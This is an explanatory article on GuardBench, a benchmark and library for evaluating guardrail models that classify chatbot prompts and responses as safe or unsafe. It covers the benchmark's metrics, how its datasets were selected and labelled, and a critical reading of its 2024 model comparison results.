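# GuardBench: a benchmark and leaderboard for models that filter unsafe AI prompts and responses

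## What GuardBench tests and how a model is run through it

GuardBench is a benchmark for guardrail models, which read a user's prompt or an AI's response and decide whether it is unsafe. Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, presented the paper *GuardBench* at a natural language processing conference in Miami in November 2024. The benchmark puts 40 safety datasets into one format. A Python library runs a model over them and computes its scores, and a public leaderboard ranks some of the results.

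A guardrail model can work at two points in a chatbot. It can check the user's prompt, so the system can reject an unsafe request before it reaches the chatbot. It can also check the chatbot's response, so the system can withhold an unsafe answer before the user sees it. Neither check changes the chatbot itself. Developers also train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but users still find ways around that training, and Bassani and Sanchez treat guardrails as a complement to it. A guardrail can fail by letting unsafe text through or by blocking a harmless question, and tuning it to reduce one kind of failure tends to increase the other.

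Content moderation models are classifiers that developers train on social media posts, mostly to detect hate and toxicity. Detoxify, from the company Unitary AI, for example, was trained on collections of toxic comments. Bassani and Sanchez argue that moderating a chatbot is a different task. People write differently to a chatbot than to one another on a forum, and the chatbot's responses differ again in style and length. The range of harms is also wider, since a chatbot may get requests about weapons, cyberattacks or self-harm, while social media datasets typically cover only hate and discrimination.

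Most guardrail models also take a moderation policy, a written list of unsafe categories that the operator supplies with the text to be judged. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, reads the policy and the text, then answers whether the text breaks the policy, so an operator can try to change what counts as unsafe by rewriting the list. The content moderation models that Bassani and Sanchez tested don't take a policy and instead learn what counts as toxic from their training data. A general-purpose language model can also act as a guardrail if an operator gives it a policy and asks whether a text breaks it, and GuardBench can score it in the same way.

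Bassani and Sanchez saw that results for guardrail models were hard to compare across papers because there was no standard benchmark. Researchers tested each new model on a few datasets, such as OpenAI's moderation set or BeaverTails, a large collection of questions and answers with safety labels. They hoped that their library would become the standard, but this does not seem to have happened yet. In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a later article made in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, Artificial Analysis still found no common standard and ran its own comparison on three open datasets. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, counted 30 downloads of the GuardBench package in a month in mid-2025. Despite its similar name, *CircleGuardBench* is a separate benchmark from the company White Circle, with its own 17 categories of harm and a score that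 includes speed.

### The task and the scores

The model classifies each text as safe or unsafe. Some texts are single prompts, which may be questions, instructions or statements. Others are conversations of one or more turns, in which the model judges only the last utterance, using any earlier turns as context. The last speaker can be either the user or the chatbot, so a good score on conversations does not always show that a model is good at checking a chatbot's answers.

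Models are not scored on whether they name the kind of harm. Bassani and Sanchez used two labels because the field has no generally accepted list of unsafe categories and several of the datasets have no categories. The benchmark also does not include the reasoning that newer reasoning models write before their final answer. *TRACE* (2026), a later benchmark for guardrails around such models, scores a guardrail on that reasoning as well as on the prompt and the response.

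Precision is the share of flagged texts that carry the label "unsafe". Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the unsafe class. The false positive rate is the share of safe texts that the model wrongly flags. Let TP stand for the unsafe texts that the model flags, FN for the unsafe texts it misses, FP for the safe texts it flags and TN for the safe texts it lets through. Then:

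$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision}+\text{Recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$$\text{False positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Bassani and Sanchez calculate their metrics with Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. The formulas for precision, recall and F1 match those in *TRACE*. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A filter with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

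Take 100 prompts, of which 61 are unsafe. A filter flags 60 of them and is right on 50.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 50 | 11 | 61 |
| Safe | 10 | 29 | 39 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Precision is 50/60 (0.833), recall is 50/61 (0.820), and F1 is 0.826. The false positive rate is 10/39, so the filter rejects about 26% of harmless prompts, which most people would not guess from the F1 score.

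The F1 formula doesn't count the 29 safe prompts that the filter correctly let through. If the test had another 900 safe prompts and the filter let them all through, F1 would stay at 0.826, but the false positive rate would drop to about 1%. An operator whose users are mostly harmless will care a lot about that difference and will need another metric to see it.

Bassani and Sanchez report only recall for the 19 of the 40 datasets in which every sample is unsafe. These datasets have no safe texts to flag by mistake, so precision is 1 for any filter that flags anything, and F1 depends only on recall but usually gives a higher number (a recall of 0.50 becomes an F1 of 0.67). The false positive rate is undefined. Low recall on these datasets can show that a filter is weak, but high recall isn't enough to show that it is good, because a filter that flags everything also scores 1.000.

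Earlier work on guardrails, including the Llama Guard paper, used the area under the precision-recall curve. To draw that curve, an evaluator takes the model's probability of "unsafe" for each text and plots precision against recall at different thresholds for flagging. The area under the curve summarizes the results across all thresholds in one number. Bassani and Sanchez rejected this metric because they found that, on a yes-or-no task, it overemphasizes precision at the expense of recall and so hides significant differences in performance, but they print no comparison to support this. Their other reason is more convincing. The metric requires a probability for every text, whereas F1 and recall need only a verdict, which makes it easier to include closed models whose owners do not expose probabilities.

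The tradeoff in using F1 is that it measures a model at only one threshold, and the same model may rank differently at another.

### A run from start to finish

The user's main task is to write one function, which Bassani calls `moderate` on the *GuardBench* package page. It takes a batch of conversations, each a list of messages, and returns a list of the probabilities that each conversation is unsafe. The same function handles a single prompt, in effect as a conversation with one message.

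That function contains everything specific to the model: the moderation policy, the wording of the request, and the step that turns the model's output into a number. For a model that outputs two raw scores, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe", the usual last step is a softmax, which converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. A model that returns only a verdict can still be tested if the function converts "unsafe" to 1 and "safe" to 0.

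With the function written, the user installs the library, which needs Python 3.10 or later, and calls its `benchmark` command with the function, a name for the model, a batch size and a choice of datasets. The rest is automatic. The library

1. downloads the chosen datasets from their original repositories;
2. converts them into its standard format;
3. passes the texts to the moderation function in batches;
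4. saves the outcomes in a folder, where the user can inspect them later;
5. computes the scores.

According to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the *GuardBench* readme, a separate `Report` class compares several models in a table and exports the table to LaTeX, the typesetting format of most scientific papers. Users can also add their own datasets and run them through the same steps, which is useful if their application has risks that the 40 public datasets miss.

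To compute F1 or recall, the library has to turn each probability into a verdict, but neither the paper nor the package page gives the threshold. The common choice is 0.5. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *harm guard* lists 0.5 as the default for a model in a different library, but that isn't evidence of what GuardBench uses.

The omission matters because F1 can stay almost the same while the false positive rate rises sharply. Suppose that a lower threshold lets the filter in the example catch six more unsafe prompts but also makes it flag eight more safe ones. It now flags 74 prompts, 56 of them correctly. F1 rises only from 0.826 to 0.830, while the false positive rate rises from 26% to 46%. Anyone who publishes a GuardBench score would do well to look up the threshold in the library's source code and report it with the result. Users can also apply their own threshold inside the moderation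 function and return only 1 or 0, since any cut-off between those values will leave the results unchanged.

A GuardBench score therefore depends on the whole set-up, not just the model weights. Two teams can use the same guardrail but give it different policies or convert its output differently, and get different F1 scores without either having made a mistake. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that researchers share their moderation functions along with the weights so that others can repeat a test.

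### Access to the data, and the 2025 update

The code is open source. Bassani says it is released under the European Union Public Licence, but the package's registry entry, as recorded by Ecosyste.ms, lists the MIT licence. A company that plans to build the library into a product should first confirm which licence applies.

Most of the datasets can be downloaded directly, but a few require authorisation. Bassani and Sanchez release the datasets they made themselves under a research-only licence and grant access on justified request, to limit misuse. These datasets are the German, French, Italian and Spanish prompts and UnsafeQA, a set of 22,180 question-and-answer pairs in which half of the answers are unsafe. Users therefore have to request access before they can run a model on all 40 datasets, and a firm with a purely commercial purpose may have to do without the multilingual prompts.

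The library may also have grown since the paper. In a *GuardBench* readme notice dated 9 October 2025, Bassani announces support for four more datasets: JBB Behaviors, NicheHazardQA, HarmEval and TechHazardQA. According to the same notice, users can also choose which metrics to display at the end of a run. The ten options include the false positive rate and the area under the precision-recall curve, a metric rejected in the paper. Some options duplicate or invert others: sensitivity is recall, the false negative rate is 1 minus recall, and specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate. F1 and recall remain the defaults, so users have to select the false positive rate to see it.

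This notice comes from a fork, a copy of the repository under another user's account, so anyone relying on it should confirm it on the project's own page. They should also check the version number, because the package page offers version 1.0.0, which Ecosyste.ms dates to 12 November 2024, eleven months before the notice, and that version probably lacks the new options. Users of that version can still calculate the false positive rate on any dataset that contains safe texts by comparing the saved outcomes with the labels.

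## How the 40 datasets were selected, labelled and extended

Of GuardBench's 40 datasets, 35 come from earlier research and five are new. To find the older ones, Bassani and Sanchez searched the literature and an online catalogue of open safety datasets, described in *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), and found more than 100 candidates. Many of these had a different purpose, such as testing whether a chatbot would comply with a harmful request, so they wrote rules to decide which ones could also test a guardrail.

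### From more than 100 candidates to 35

A dataset had to contain chats between users and an AI assistant, open-ended questions or instructions, or other text that someone could type as a prompt. Its unsafe texts had to fall under widely recognised kinds of harm, such as violence or self-harm. It also had to be publicly downloadable from GitHub or Hugging Face under a permissive licence, and it had to be in English, because most available safety datasets are. Röttger and colleagues count 144 safety datasets, of which 113 are exclusively in English. The library fetches each dataset from its original repository, so Bassani and Sanchez excluded datasets that users must build themselves or unlock with a password. They made at least one exception to the licence rule, for HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful questions with a custom licence.

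GuardBench excludes multiple-choice tests and sentence-completion tasks because these are hard to convert into texts for a guardrail to judge. It also excludes any dataset labelled by an automatic tool, such as the toxicity scorer Perspective API. The paper doesn't explain why, but a later benchmark shows that a guardrail's score on such labels depends heavily on the cut-off chosen for the tool. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) took 67,521 of its 79,331 samples from RealToxicityPrompts, which GuardBench excludes, and labelled a text unsafe if its Perspective score was above 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.3, 90.6% of the samples would be unsafe, and with 0.7 only 24.5%.

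GuardBench also excludes datasets of posts from social networks and forums, because people write differently there and these datasets mostly cover hate. The benchmark still includes a lot of hate speech, since the rule applies to the source of a text. DynaHate, HateCheck, Hatemoji Check and ToxiGen all qualify because people, templates or language models produced their texts for research. HateCheck's creators made it to test hate speech detectors, and its 3,728 entries are statements, not requests to a chatbot.

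The most consequential exclusion is jailbreak datasets, which contain prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. Bassani and Sanchez left them out because such attacks were not their main focus, but kept the underlying harmful requests without the adversarial wording. GuardBench therefore mostly tests how well a guardrail recognises undisguised harm. The Joint Research Centre's later study *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found most guardrail models unreliable on deliberately altered inputs.

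### What the datasets contain

The rules left 28 datasets of prompts and seven of conversations. The table shows their total sizes, added up from the size Bassani and Sanchez list for each dataset. The unsafe shares are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Type | Datasets | Of which all unsafe | Size of each | Total texts | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts: instructions | 10 | 9 | 40 to 977 | 2,698 | 96% |
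| Prompts: questions | 7 | 6 | 200 to 1,960 | 4,819 | 95% |
| Prompts: statements | 7 | 2 | 574 to 4,120 | 12,572 | 61% |
| Prompts: mixed | 4 | 2 | 100 to 5,083 | 10,132 | 42% |
| Conversations: one turn | 1 | 0 | 11,088 | 11,088 | 55% |
| Conversations: several turns | 6 | 0 | 350 to 25,029 | 46,279 | 51% |
| New: translated prompts | 4 | 0 | 30,852 | 123,408 | 61% |
| New: UnsafeQA | 1 | 0 | 22,180 | 22,180 | 50% |

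Nineteen of the datasets contain only unsafe texts, so they cannot show whether a model wrongly flags safe ones. They hold about 5% of the benchmark's texts but fill nearly half the rows in a table that lists results by dataset. Bassani and Sanchez advise using them only to find weaknesses. In 11 of the 19, the labels come from how the dataset was made rather than from annotators judging each text. For HarmfulQ, for example, researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write 200 harmful questions, and all 200 count as unsafe.

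XSTest is the dataset designed to catch wrongful flagging. Of its 450 questions, about 250 are harmless but contain alarming words (how to kill a computer process, for instance), and the rest are unsafe. That is enough to expose a filter that reacts to keywords, but not to measure small differences between two good filters.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *POLY-GUARD* that GuardBench inherits the faults of its source datasets and does not sort texts finely by domain. They say that datasets such as AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT consist mainly of openly harmful requests, which are easy to spot. Others, including BeaverTails and Toxic Chat, are subtler, but the researchers say these cover too few domains and lack difficult harmless examples. XSTest has such examples but is small.

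The objection is fair, and Bassani and Sanchez concede part of it: GuardBench may lack content that is unsafe only in certain applications, such as finance. Kang and colleagues instead drew more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law and education. They then had language models write texts that break each rule, plus harmless texts on the same topic. Their test covers specialised harms much better and has many more safe examples that are hard to classify, but nearly all of it is synthetic. A bank would learn more from the test's finance section than from GuardBench, but would still need examples from its own customers.

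### Reducing the labels to safe and unsafe

Of the 35 datasets, 29 needed no conversion because 19 were entirely unsafe and 10 already had yes-or-no labels. Bassani and Sanchez had to decide how to convert the other six.

An answer in BeaverTails counts as unsafe if it falls into any of 14 categories of harm. These include terrorism and child abuse, but also "controversial topics, politics" and "non-violent unethical behavior". A guardrail can therefore lose points on this dataset for allowing political argument, even when its operator wants it to.

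OpenAI's moderation set is handled the same way, but its list is shorter, with eight categories that are all forms of sexual content, hate, violence, harassment or self-harm. Fraud is not among them, so a request for help with a scam would count as safe in this dataset unless it also fell under one of the eight. SimpleSafetyTests, another of the 35, has a category for scams and fraud. Bassani and Sanchez inspected the category lists and concluded that all the datasets share one distinction between safe and unsafe. That is probably true of the clearest cases, but because the lists differ, similar texts could have opposite labels in different datasets.

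ProsocialDialog, the largest of the older datasets with 25,029 samples, has five levels: casual, possibly needs caution, probably needs caution, needs caution, and needs intervention. Bassani and Sanchez count the last two as unsafe and the other three as safe. The difference between "probably needs caution" and "needs caution" must be hard to judge, but they give no reason for dividing the levels there and don't test how scores would change if the boundary moved.

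The two DICES datasets lose the most information in conversion. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, built them to record how much people disagree about safety. They took conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, and asked a varied pool of raters to judge them for harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. In the larger set, each of 990 conversations has 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India. In the smaller one, 123 Americans rated all 350 conversations, and the team kept 104 of these raters after removing those who had done careless work. Most annotation projects use three to five raters, but Aroyo and colleagues wanted enough ratings to compare people of different ages, genders and ethnic groups. They criticise earlier datasets for assuming that safety has a single ground truth.

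Bassani and Sanchez reduce the ratings to a single label by majority vote, counting ties as safe. With 104 raters, a conversation that 53 people find unsafe gets the same label as one that all 104 find unsafe, but if one of the 53 changed their rating, the vote would tie and the label would become "safe". The label also omits who disagreed, so a reply that most raters in one group find unsafe is labelled "safe" if the other raters outvote them.

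Some cutoff between safe and unsafe is unavoidable, since a filter must either block a text or let it through, and the two DICES sets have only 1,340 conversations in total. But a user looking at a guardrail's errors on DICES can't tell a mistake from a case that split the raters without going back to the original files. The label the library reads is also worth checking in the code, because one passage in the GuardBench appendix describes the majority vote, while a later entry lists both sets as already labelled. The smaller set does come with a separate label from a safety expert.

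Results based on only two labels also don't show whether a guardrail correctly identifies what is wrong with a text. Harsh and colleagues complain that GuardBench leaves results scattered across datasets with no common categories. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to supply such categories with GuardZoo, a benchmark that sorts 32,460 samples from nine sources into 15 unsafe categories. Three of the sources (Toxic Chat, BeaverTails and OpenAI's moderation set) are also in GuardBench.

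Mo and colleagues expected mismatches and noise if they mapped the old labels onto the new list, so they relabelled everything. Three language models from different companies judged each sample. Where all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories, as they did for 20,133 samples, their answer became the label. People decided the remaining 12,327 (38%), on which the models disagreed despite using the same list. That 38% isn't an error rate for the old labels, because the models may have agreed that a text was unsafe and differed only on the category.

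On this benchmark, the guardrail model Qwen3Guard-8B, without extra training, scored an F1 of 80.2 out of 100 at telling safe texts from unsafe ones. Its macro F1 on the categories, which averages the F1 of each category with equal weight, was 26.6. Part of the gap arises because the model had been trained on a different set of categories. Training on GuardZoo removed much of the deficit, raising the scores to 91.3 and 70.5. The safe/unsafe score may be enough for an operator who blocks every unsafe text in the same way. An operator who wants to send messages about self-harm to a helpline and reject requests for weapons also needs the category score, which GuardBench doesn't provide.

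### The translated prompts

To test guardrails in languages other than English, Bassani and Sanchez translated 25 of the 28 prompt datasets into German, French, Italian and Spanish. The translations form four datasets, PromptsDE, PromptsFR, PromptsIT and PromptsES, with 30,852 prompts each. PromptsEN contains the original English prompts.

The translations come from MADLAD-400-3B-MT, a Google translation model. It translated short prompts well but had trouble with long chatbot responses, as did two larger versions, so no conversations were translated. MITRE, a set of 977 prompts about cyberattacks and the only one of the 35 datasets devoted to cybersecurity, was also left out, because the model translated its long, technical texts inaccurately. The other two omissions, HEx-PHI and DecodingTrust Stereotypes, were due to licences.

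Native speakers checked four prompts from each translated dataset, or about 100 per language, and rated the translations from 1 (wrong) to 5 (perfect). The average rating was above 4, which suggests the translations are generally good, but the check covered only about 0.3% of the prompts. Four prompts were checked per dataset regardless of size, whether it had 40 prompts or, like DynaHate, 4,120. The speakers also didn't check whether the original labels still fit the translated prompts. If the translation model turned a slur into a milder word, the prompt would still be labelled unsafe, and a guardrail that let it through would be marked wrong.

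Since the pool simply combines the datasets, the large ones dominate it. The figures in the next table are calculated from the sizes and unsafe shares that Bassani and Sanchez list, so those for safe prompts are estimates.

| Source | Prompts | Share of prompts | Safe prompts | Share of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaHate, HateCheck, Hatemoji Check, ToxiGen | 9,381 | 34% | 3,830 | 34% |
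| Toxic Chat | 5,083 | 18% | 4,730 | 42% |
| AART | 3,269 | 12% | 0 | 0% |
| HarmfulQA questions | 1,960 | 7% | 0 | 0% |
| OpenAI moderation set | 1,680 | 6% | 1,160 | 10% |
| SafeText | 1,465 | 5% | 1,100 | 10% |
| XSTest | 450 | 2% | 250 | 2% |
| The other 15 datasets | 4,474 | 16% | 100 | 1% |

Four hate speech datasets make up about a third of the pool, so a guardrail that recognises hate well has a clear advantage, regardless of how it handles questions about weapons or fraud. About three quarters of the safe prompts come from those four sets and Toxic Chat, which collects prompts from real conversations with chatbots. XSTest supplies only about 2%, so wrongly flagging every harmless question in it would barely change a guardrail's result on the pool.

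These rows add up to 27,762 prompts, 3,090 fewer than the stated 30,852. Including the three omitted datasets would raise the total only to 30,221. Bassani and Sanchez do not explain the difference. If the larger total is right, the hate speech sets account for at least 30% of the pool and Toxic Chat for at least 16%, so the proportions change little. A user who needs exact shares can count the prompts in the downloaded files.

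### UnsafeQA

The fifth new dataset tests whether a guardrail can judge a chatbot's answers. Bassani and Sanchez took thousands of unanswered harmful questions and instructions from earlier research and had a publicly available uncensored model answer them. They told the model to answer unsafely in half of the 22,180 prompt-answer pairs. For the rest, they told it to be safe, helpful and pro-social, and warned it that the requests came from malicious users. They left out the datasets of statements because a statement doesn't call for an answer in the same way.

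By the listed sizes, the source datasets hold about 11,080 unsafe prompts, almost half of UnsafeQA's 22,180 items. This suggests that each prompt appears twice, once with a safe answer and once with an unsafe one. If so, the design is good, because a guardrail can't determine the label from the question alone. But every question is harmful, so UnsafeQA doesn't test whether a guardrail wrongly flags ordinary answers to ordinary questions, which are most of what it would handle in use. The safe answers are also unusual, because the instructions were meant to limit refusals, and a flat refusal is a common response to a harmful request.

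The label records what the model was instructed to do. Nobody read all 22,180 answers to see whether it had complied. Bassani and Sanchez checked a sample by hand and found the model "surprisingly good" at producing the expected kind of answer, but they don't report the sample size or the number of errors. Even a few errors would matter when comparing strong models. If 5% of the answers in each half went against the instructions, a guardrail that judged every answer correctly would get an F1 of 0.95, and a rival could score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels.

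## What the 2024 comparison of models found

In 2024, Bassani and Sanchez tested 12 models on all 40 datasets. They tested one of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct, with two different moderation policies, so the results have 13 entries. Because their hardware was limited, they only tested models with up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, a rough measure of its size). They did not test any closed commercial services, such as OpenAI's moderation service or Perspective API.

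| Model | Kind | Parameters | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Guardrail | 6.7 billion | Llama 2, fine-tuned |
| Llama Guard 2 | Guardrail | 8.0 billion | Llama 3, fine-tuned |
| Llama Guard Defensive | Guardrail | 6.7 billion | Llama Guard, fine-tuned again with a strict policy |
| Llama Guard Permissive | Guardrail | 6.7 billion | Llama Guard, fine-tuned again with a permissive policy |
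| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 7.2 billion | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on BeaverTails, Toxic Chat and LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| Toxic Chat T5 | Guardrail | 0.74 billion | T5 Large, fine-tuned on Toxic Chat |
| ToxiGen HateBERT, ToxiGen RoBERTa | Content moderation | 0.11 and 0.36 billion | Two older language models, fine-tuned on ToxiGen |
| Detoxify (three versions) | Content moderation | 0.11 to 0.28 billion | Older language models, fine-tuned on toxic comments |
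| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | General-purpose | 7.2 billion | No training as a safety filter |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. The paper gives one score per model and dataset, without confidence intervals, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

### Prompts

Guardrail models did better than content moderation models on prompts. On PromptsEN, the pooled English prompts, the five large guardrail models had F1 scores between 0.816 and 0.861, and the content moderation models between 0.420 and 0.651. The gap was widest on plain requests for help with something harmful. Llama Guard Defensive flagged all 100 prompts in MaliciousInstruct, while ToxiGen RoBERTa and the three versions of Detoxify flagged none. Those classifiers learned to detect insults and slurs, which such requests need not contain. The Detoxify models did better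 on HateCheck, where the harm is hate speech, with F1 scores between 0.757 and 0.803.

Bassani and Sanchez point out that size may explain part of the gap, because most of the guardrail models are many times larger. The only small one, Toxic Chat T5, scores 0.583 on PromptsEN, below the even smaller ToxiGen HateBERT at 0.651.

The two researchers name Llama Guard Defensive and MD-Judge as the best models on prompts and find them too close to pick a winner. Llama Guard Defensive ranks this high because of its recall. Excluding Mistral's second policy, it has the highest recall on 15 of the 19 datasets that contain only unsafe prompts, counting one tie. It never comes first on the nine prompt datasets that also contain safe prompts.

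A filter that flags too readily would score this way, and Bassani and Sanchez suspect that Llama Guard Defensive does so, based on its result on XSTest, which tests for wrongful flagging. Its F1 there is 0.783, against 0.891 for Llama Guard 2. An F1 of 0.783 means that it wrongly flagged at most about 111 of the 250 safe questions (44%), and it flagged that many only if it also caught every unsafe one. The same calculation for Llama Guard 2 gives at most 49 (20%).

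MD-Judge has a different advantage, because its training data included Toxic Chat, one of those nine datasets. Averaged over the other eight, F1 is 0.739 for Llama Guard 2, 0.716 for Llama Guard Defensive and 0.712 for MD-Judge. This average is crude, because the datasets differ in size and in their share of unsafe prompts. Still, it gives little support to the paper's statement that both leading models surpass Llama Guard 2, unless the operator cares mainly about recall. Llama Guard 2 does perform poorly on Toxic Chat's real user prompts, scoring only 0.422, compared with 0.678 for Llama Guard Permissive.

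Models that score similarly on the pool can differ widely on a single dataset. On MITRE, the set of cyberattack prompts, Llama Guard catches about 125 prompts (recall 0.128) and Llama Guard 2 catches about 847 (0.867). Llama Guard 2's newer base model is one possible reason, but Llama Guard Defensive reaches 0.813 on the same base as the original, so that model's extra training, its stricter policy or both must explain its higher recall. For anyone choosing a filter for a coding assistant, the MITRE row is a better starting point than the overall scores.

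### Conversations

Bassani and Sanchez name MD-Judge as the best model on conversations. It scores highest on six of the eight datasets, including BeaverTails (0.887), which it was trained on, and UnsafeQA (0.842), where the next best model scores 0.793. Llama Guard Defensive scores higher than MD-Judge on the other two, with 0.764 against 0.676 on HarmfulQA and 0.792 against 0.720 on ProsocialDialog. Those two datasets contain about 90% of the benchmark's multi-turn conversations, so the best model for multi-turn conversations depends on whether each dataset or each conversation counts equally.

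No model scores above 0.342 on DICES 350, about half of what a filter would score by flagging every conversation. The labels may be part of the reason, since raters often disagreed on this dataset. Llama Guard has an F1 of 0.000 on ConvAbuse, a dataset about abusive language, because it caught none of the roughly 130 unsafe conversations among the 853. The paper doesn't discuss this result, which could just as easily come from the policy or the way the conversations were formatted as from the model, so the test would be worth rerunning before anyone relies on it.

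Content moderation models often score closer to guardrail models on conversations than on prompts. The subjects of the datasets seem to explain this better than the context from earlier turns, which Bassani and Sanchez think is the probable cause. Detoxify's three versions score between 0.669 and 0.676 on ConvAbuse but between 0.046 and 0.072 on UnsafeQA, where the harm lies mostly in what the chatbot explains or advises. They find abuse in conversations but miss dangerous instructions, much as they do with single prompts.

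The paper also notes that ToxiGen HateBERT performs close to Llama Guard with a tiny fraction of its parameters, and raises the question of whether large filters are worth the resources they need. On UnsafeQA, the two models score 0.674 and 0.668. But flagging every answer would score 0.667, so these scores don't show that either model can tell safe answers from unsafe ones.

### Languages other than English

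The next table gives F1 on the same pool of prompts in five languages.

| Model | English | German | French | Italian | Spanish | Fall from English to Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard Defensive | 0.850 | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.819 | 0.832 | 0.031 |
| Llama Guard Permissive | 0.841 | 0.791 | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.812 | 0.047 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.828 | 0.728 | 0.734 | 0.732 | 0.759 | 0.096 |
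| Llama Guard | 0.816 | 0.718 | 0.714 | 0.708 | 0.734 | 0.108 |
| Mistral, own policy | 0.804 | 0.704 | 0.697 | 0.659 | 0.709 | 0.145 |
| MD-Judge | 0.861 | 0.683 | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.721 | 0.197 |
| Detoxify Multilingual | 0.456 | 0.079 | 0.435 | 0.429 | 0.432 | 0.027 |

MD-Judge ranks first in English but behind all four versions of Llama Guard in every other language. Bassani and Sanchez call the results of Llama Guard Defensive encouraging but don't explain why it still performs so well outside English. They say only that the initial training of the Llama and Mistral models included several languages, and that only Detoxify Multilingual was trained to classify safety in more than one language.

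All the models were tested on the same translations, so poor translation alone can't explain why one loses 0.031 and another 0.197. The base model may matter, since the two models built on Mistral lose the most. Fine-tuning also seems to matter, because the Defensive and Permissive versions, which were fine-tuned from Llama Guard, lose less than half as much as it does.

But that extra training wasn't multilingual, so it may just have made the models more likely to flag prompts in general. Even the Permissive version matches or beats the original's recall on all 19 datasets that contain only unsafe content. Most of the pooled prompts are unsafe, so a model that flags too many loses little F1. The paper doesn't report the false positive rate in each language, so it's unclear whether Llama Guard Defensive recognises harm in Italian or just blocks more. An operator with Italian users would need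 to measure that rate before picking a model from this table.

### The policy experiment

MD-Judge is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B and beats Mistral-7B-Instruct on most datasets. To find out whether this was due to the training or the policy, Bassani and Sanchez gave Mistral-7B-Instruct MD-Judge's policy instead of the one Mistral's developers recommend. The two policies overlap a lot in meaning but differ in wording and structure.

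With the new policy, Mistral improved on 36 of the 40 datasets. Its F1 on Toxic Chat rose from 0.415 to 0.671, and it beat MD-Judge on 20 datasets. But its F1 on HarmfulQA's conversations fell from 0.648 to 0.427, and its recall on Do Anything Now, a set of 390 harmful questions, fell from 0.810 to 0.574. MD-Judge scored 0.676 on HarmfulQA with the same policy, so wording that suits a fine-tuned model can work poorly for a related model without that fine-tuning.

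Bassani and Sanchez conclude that a well-written policy is crucial, and that existing training datasets may be too weak to produce a model much better than a general-purpose one with good instructions. The first conclusion is sound, at least for Mistral, because only the policy changed between its two runs, but the second is much less certain.

Several of Mistral's 20 wins over MD-Judge are very small. On CatQA (550 questions) and SimpleSafetyTests (100 prompts), Mistral won by a single text. Four more wins come from translations of one pool of prompts into four languages in which MD-Judge is weak. On the English version, MD-Judge is slightly ahead, at 0.861 to 0.856. On conversations, MD-Judge wins on six of the eight datasets. Its recall on MITRE is 0.739, about twice Mistral's 0.367, although its listed training datasets don't include MITRE. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have helped little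 with ordinary English prompts and a good deal with chatbot answers and cyberattacks.

The experiment also didn't test MD-Judge with Mistral's policy, which would have shown how much the fine-tuned model depends on the wording of its own policy. Mistral-7B-Instruct's developers had already trained it to follow instructions, so it isn't an untrained baseline. With one base model and two policies, the experiment shows that a prompted general-purpose model can compete with a guardrail model of the same size, but not that fine-tuning is generally a waste of effort.

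### General-purpose models as filters after 2024

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests the effect of fine-tuning more directly. OpenAI made the two safeguard models by fine-tuning its gpt-oss models, which are general-purpose reasoning models with downloadable weights, to label text under whatever policy the operator supplies. The report compares each safeguard model with the gpt-oss model it was made from, and with GPT-5 in its reasoning mode.

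| Model | F1, OpenAI moderation set | F1, Toxic Chat | Accuracy with several policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.4% | 76.7% | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9% | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 75.9% | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 79.8% | 81.0% | 43.2% |

The last column shows results from a test in which OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every one. Fine-tuning added two to four points on the two public datasets but 11 to 14 points on this harder task. That fits the GuardBench result for simple safe/unsafe prompts, and suggests that such datasets don't measure much of what fine-tuning can do. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the multi-policy dataset is internal, so outsiders can't repeat that test.

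OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than its policy-reading models. It warns that those models are slow and need a lot of computing power. In its own systems, it uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content the larger model examines.

In 2026 Artificial Analysis included the two gpt-oss models in its comparison of 15 filters. The test covered only prompts, not chatbot answers. Of the 7,232 prompts, 5,083 came from Toxic Chat, 450 from XSTest and 1,699 from WildGuardTest, a newer dataset that isn't among GuardBench's 40. The headline score is the average of the three F1 scores, so each XSTest prompt counts for about 11 times as much as a Toxic Chat prompt.

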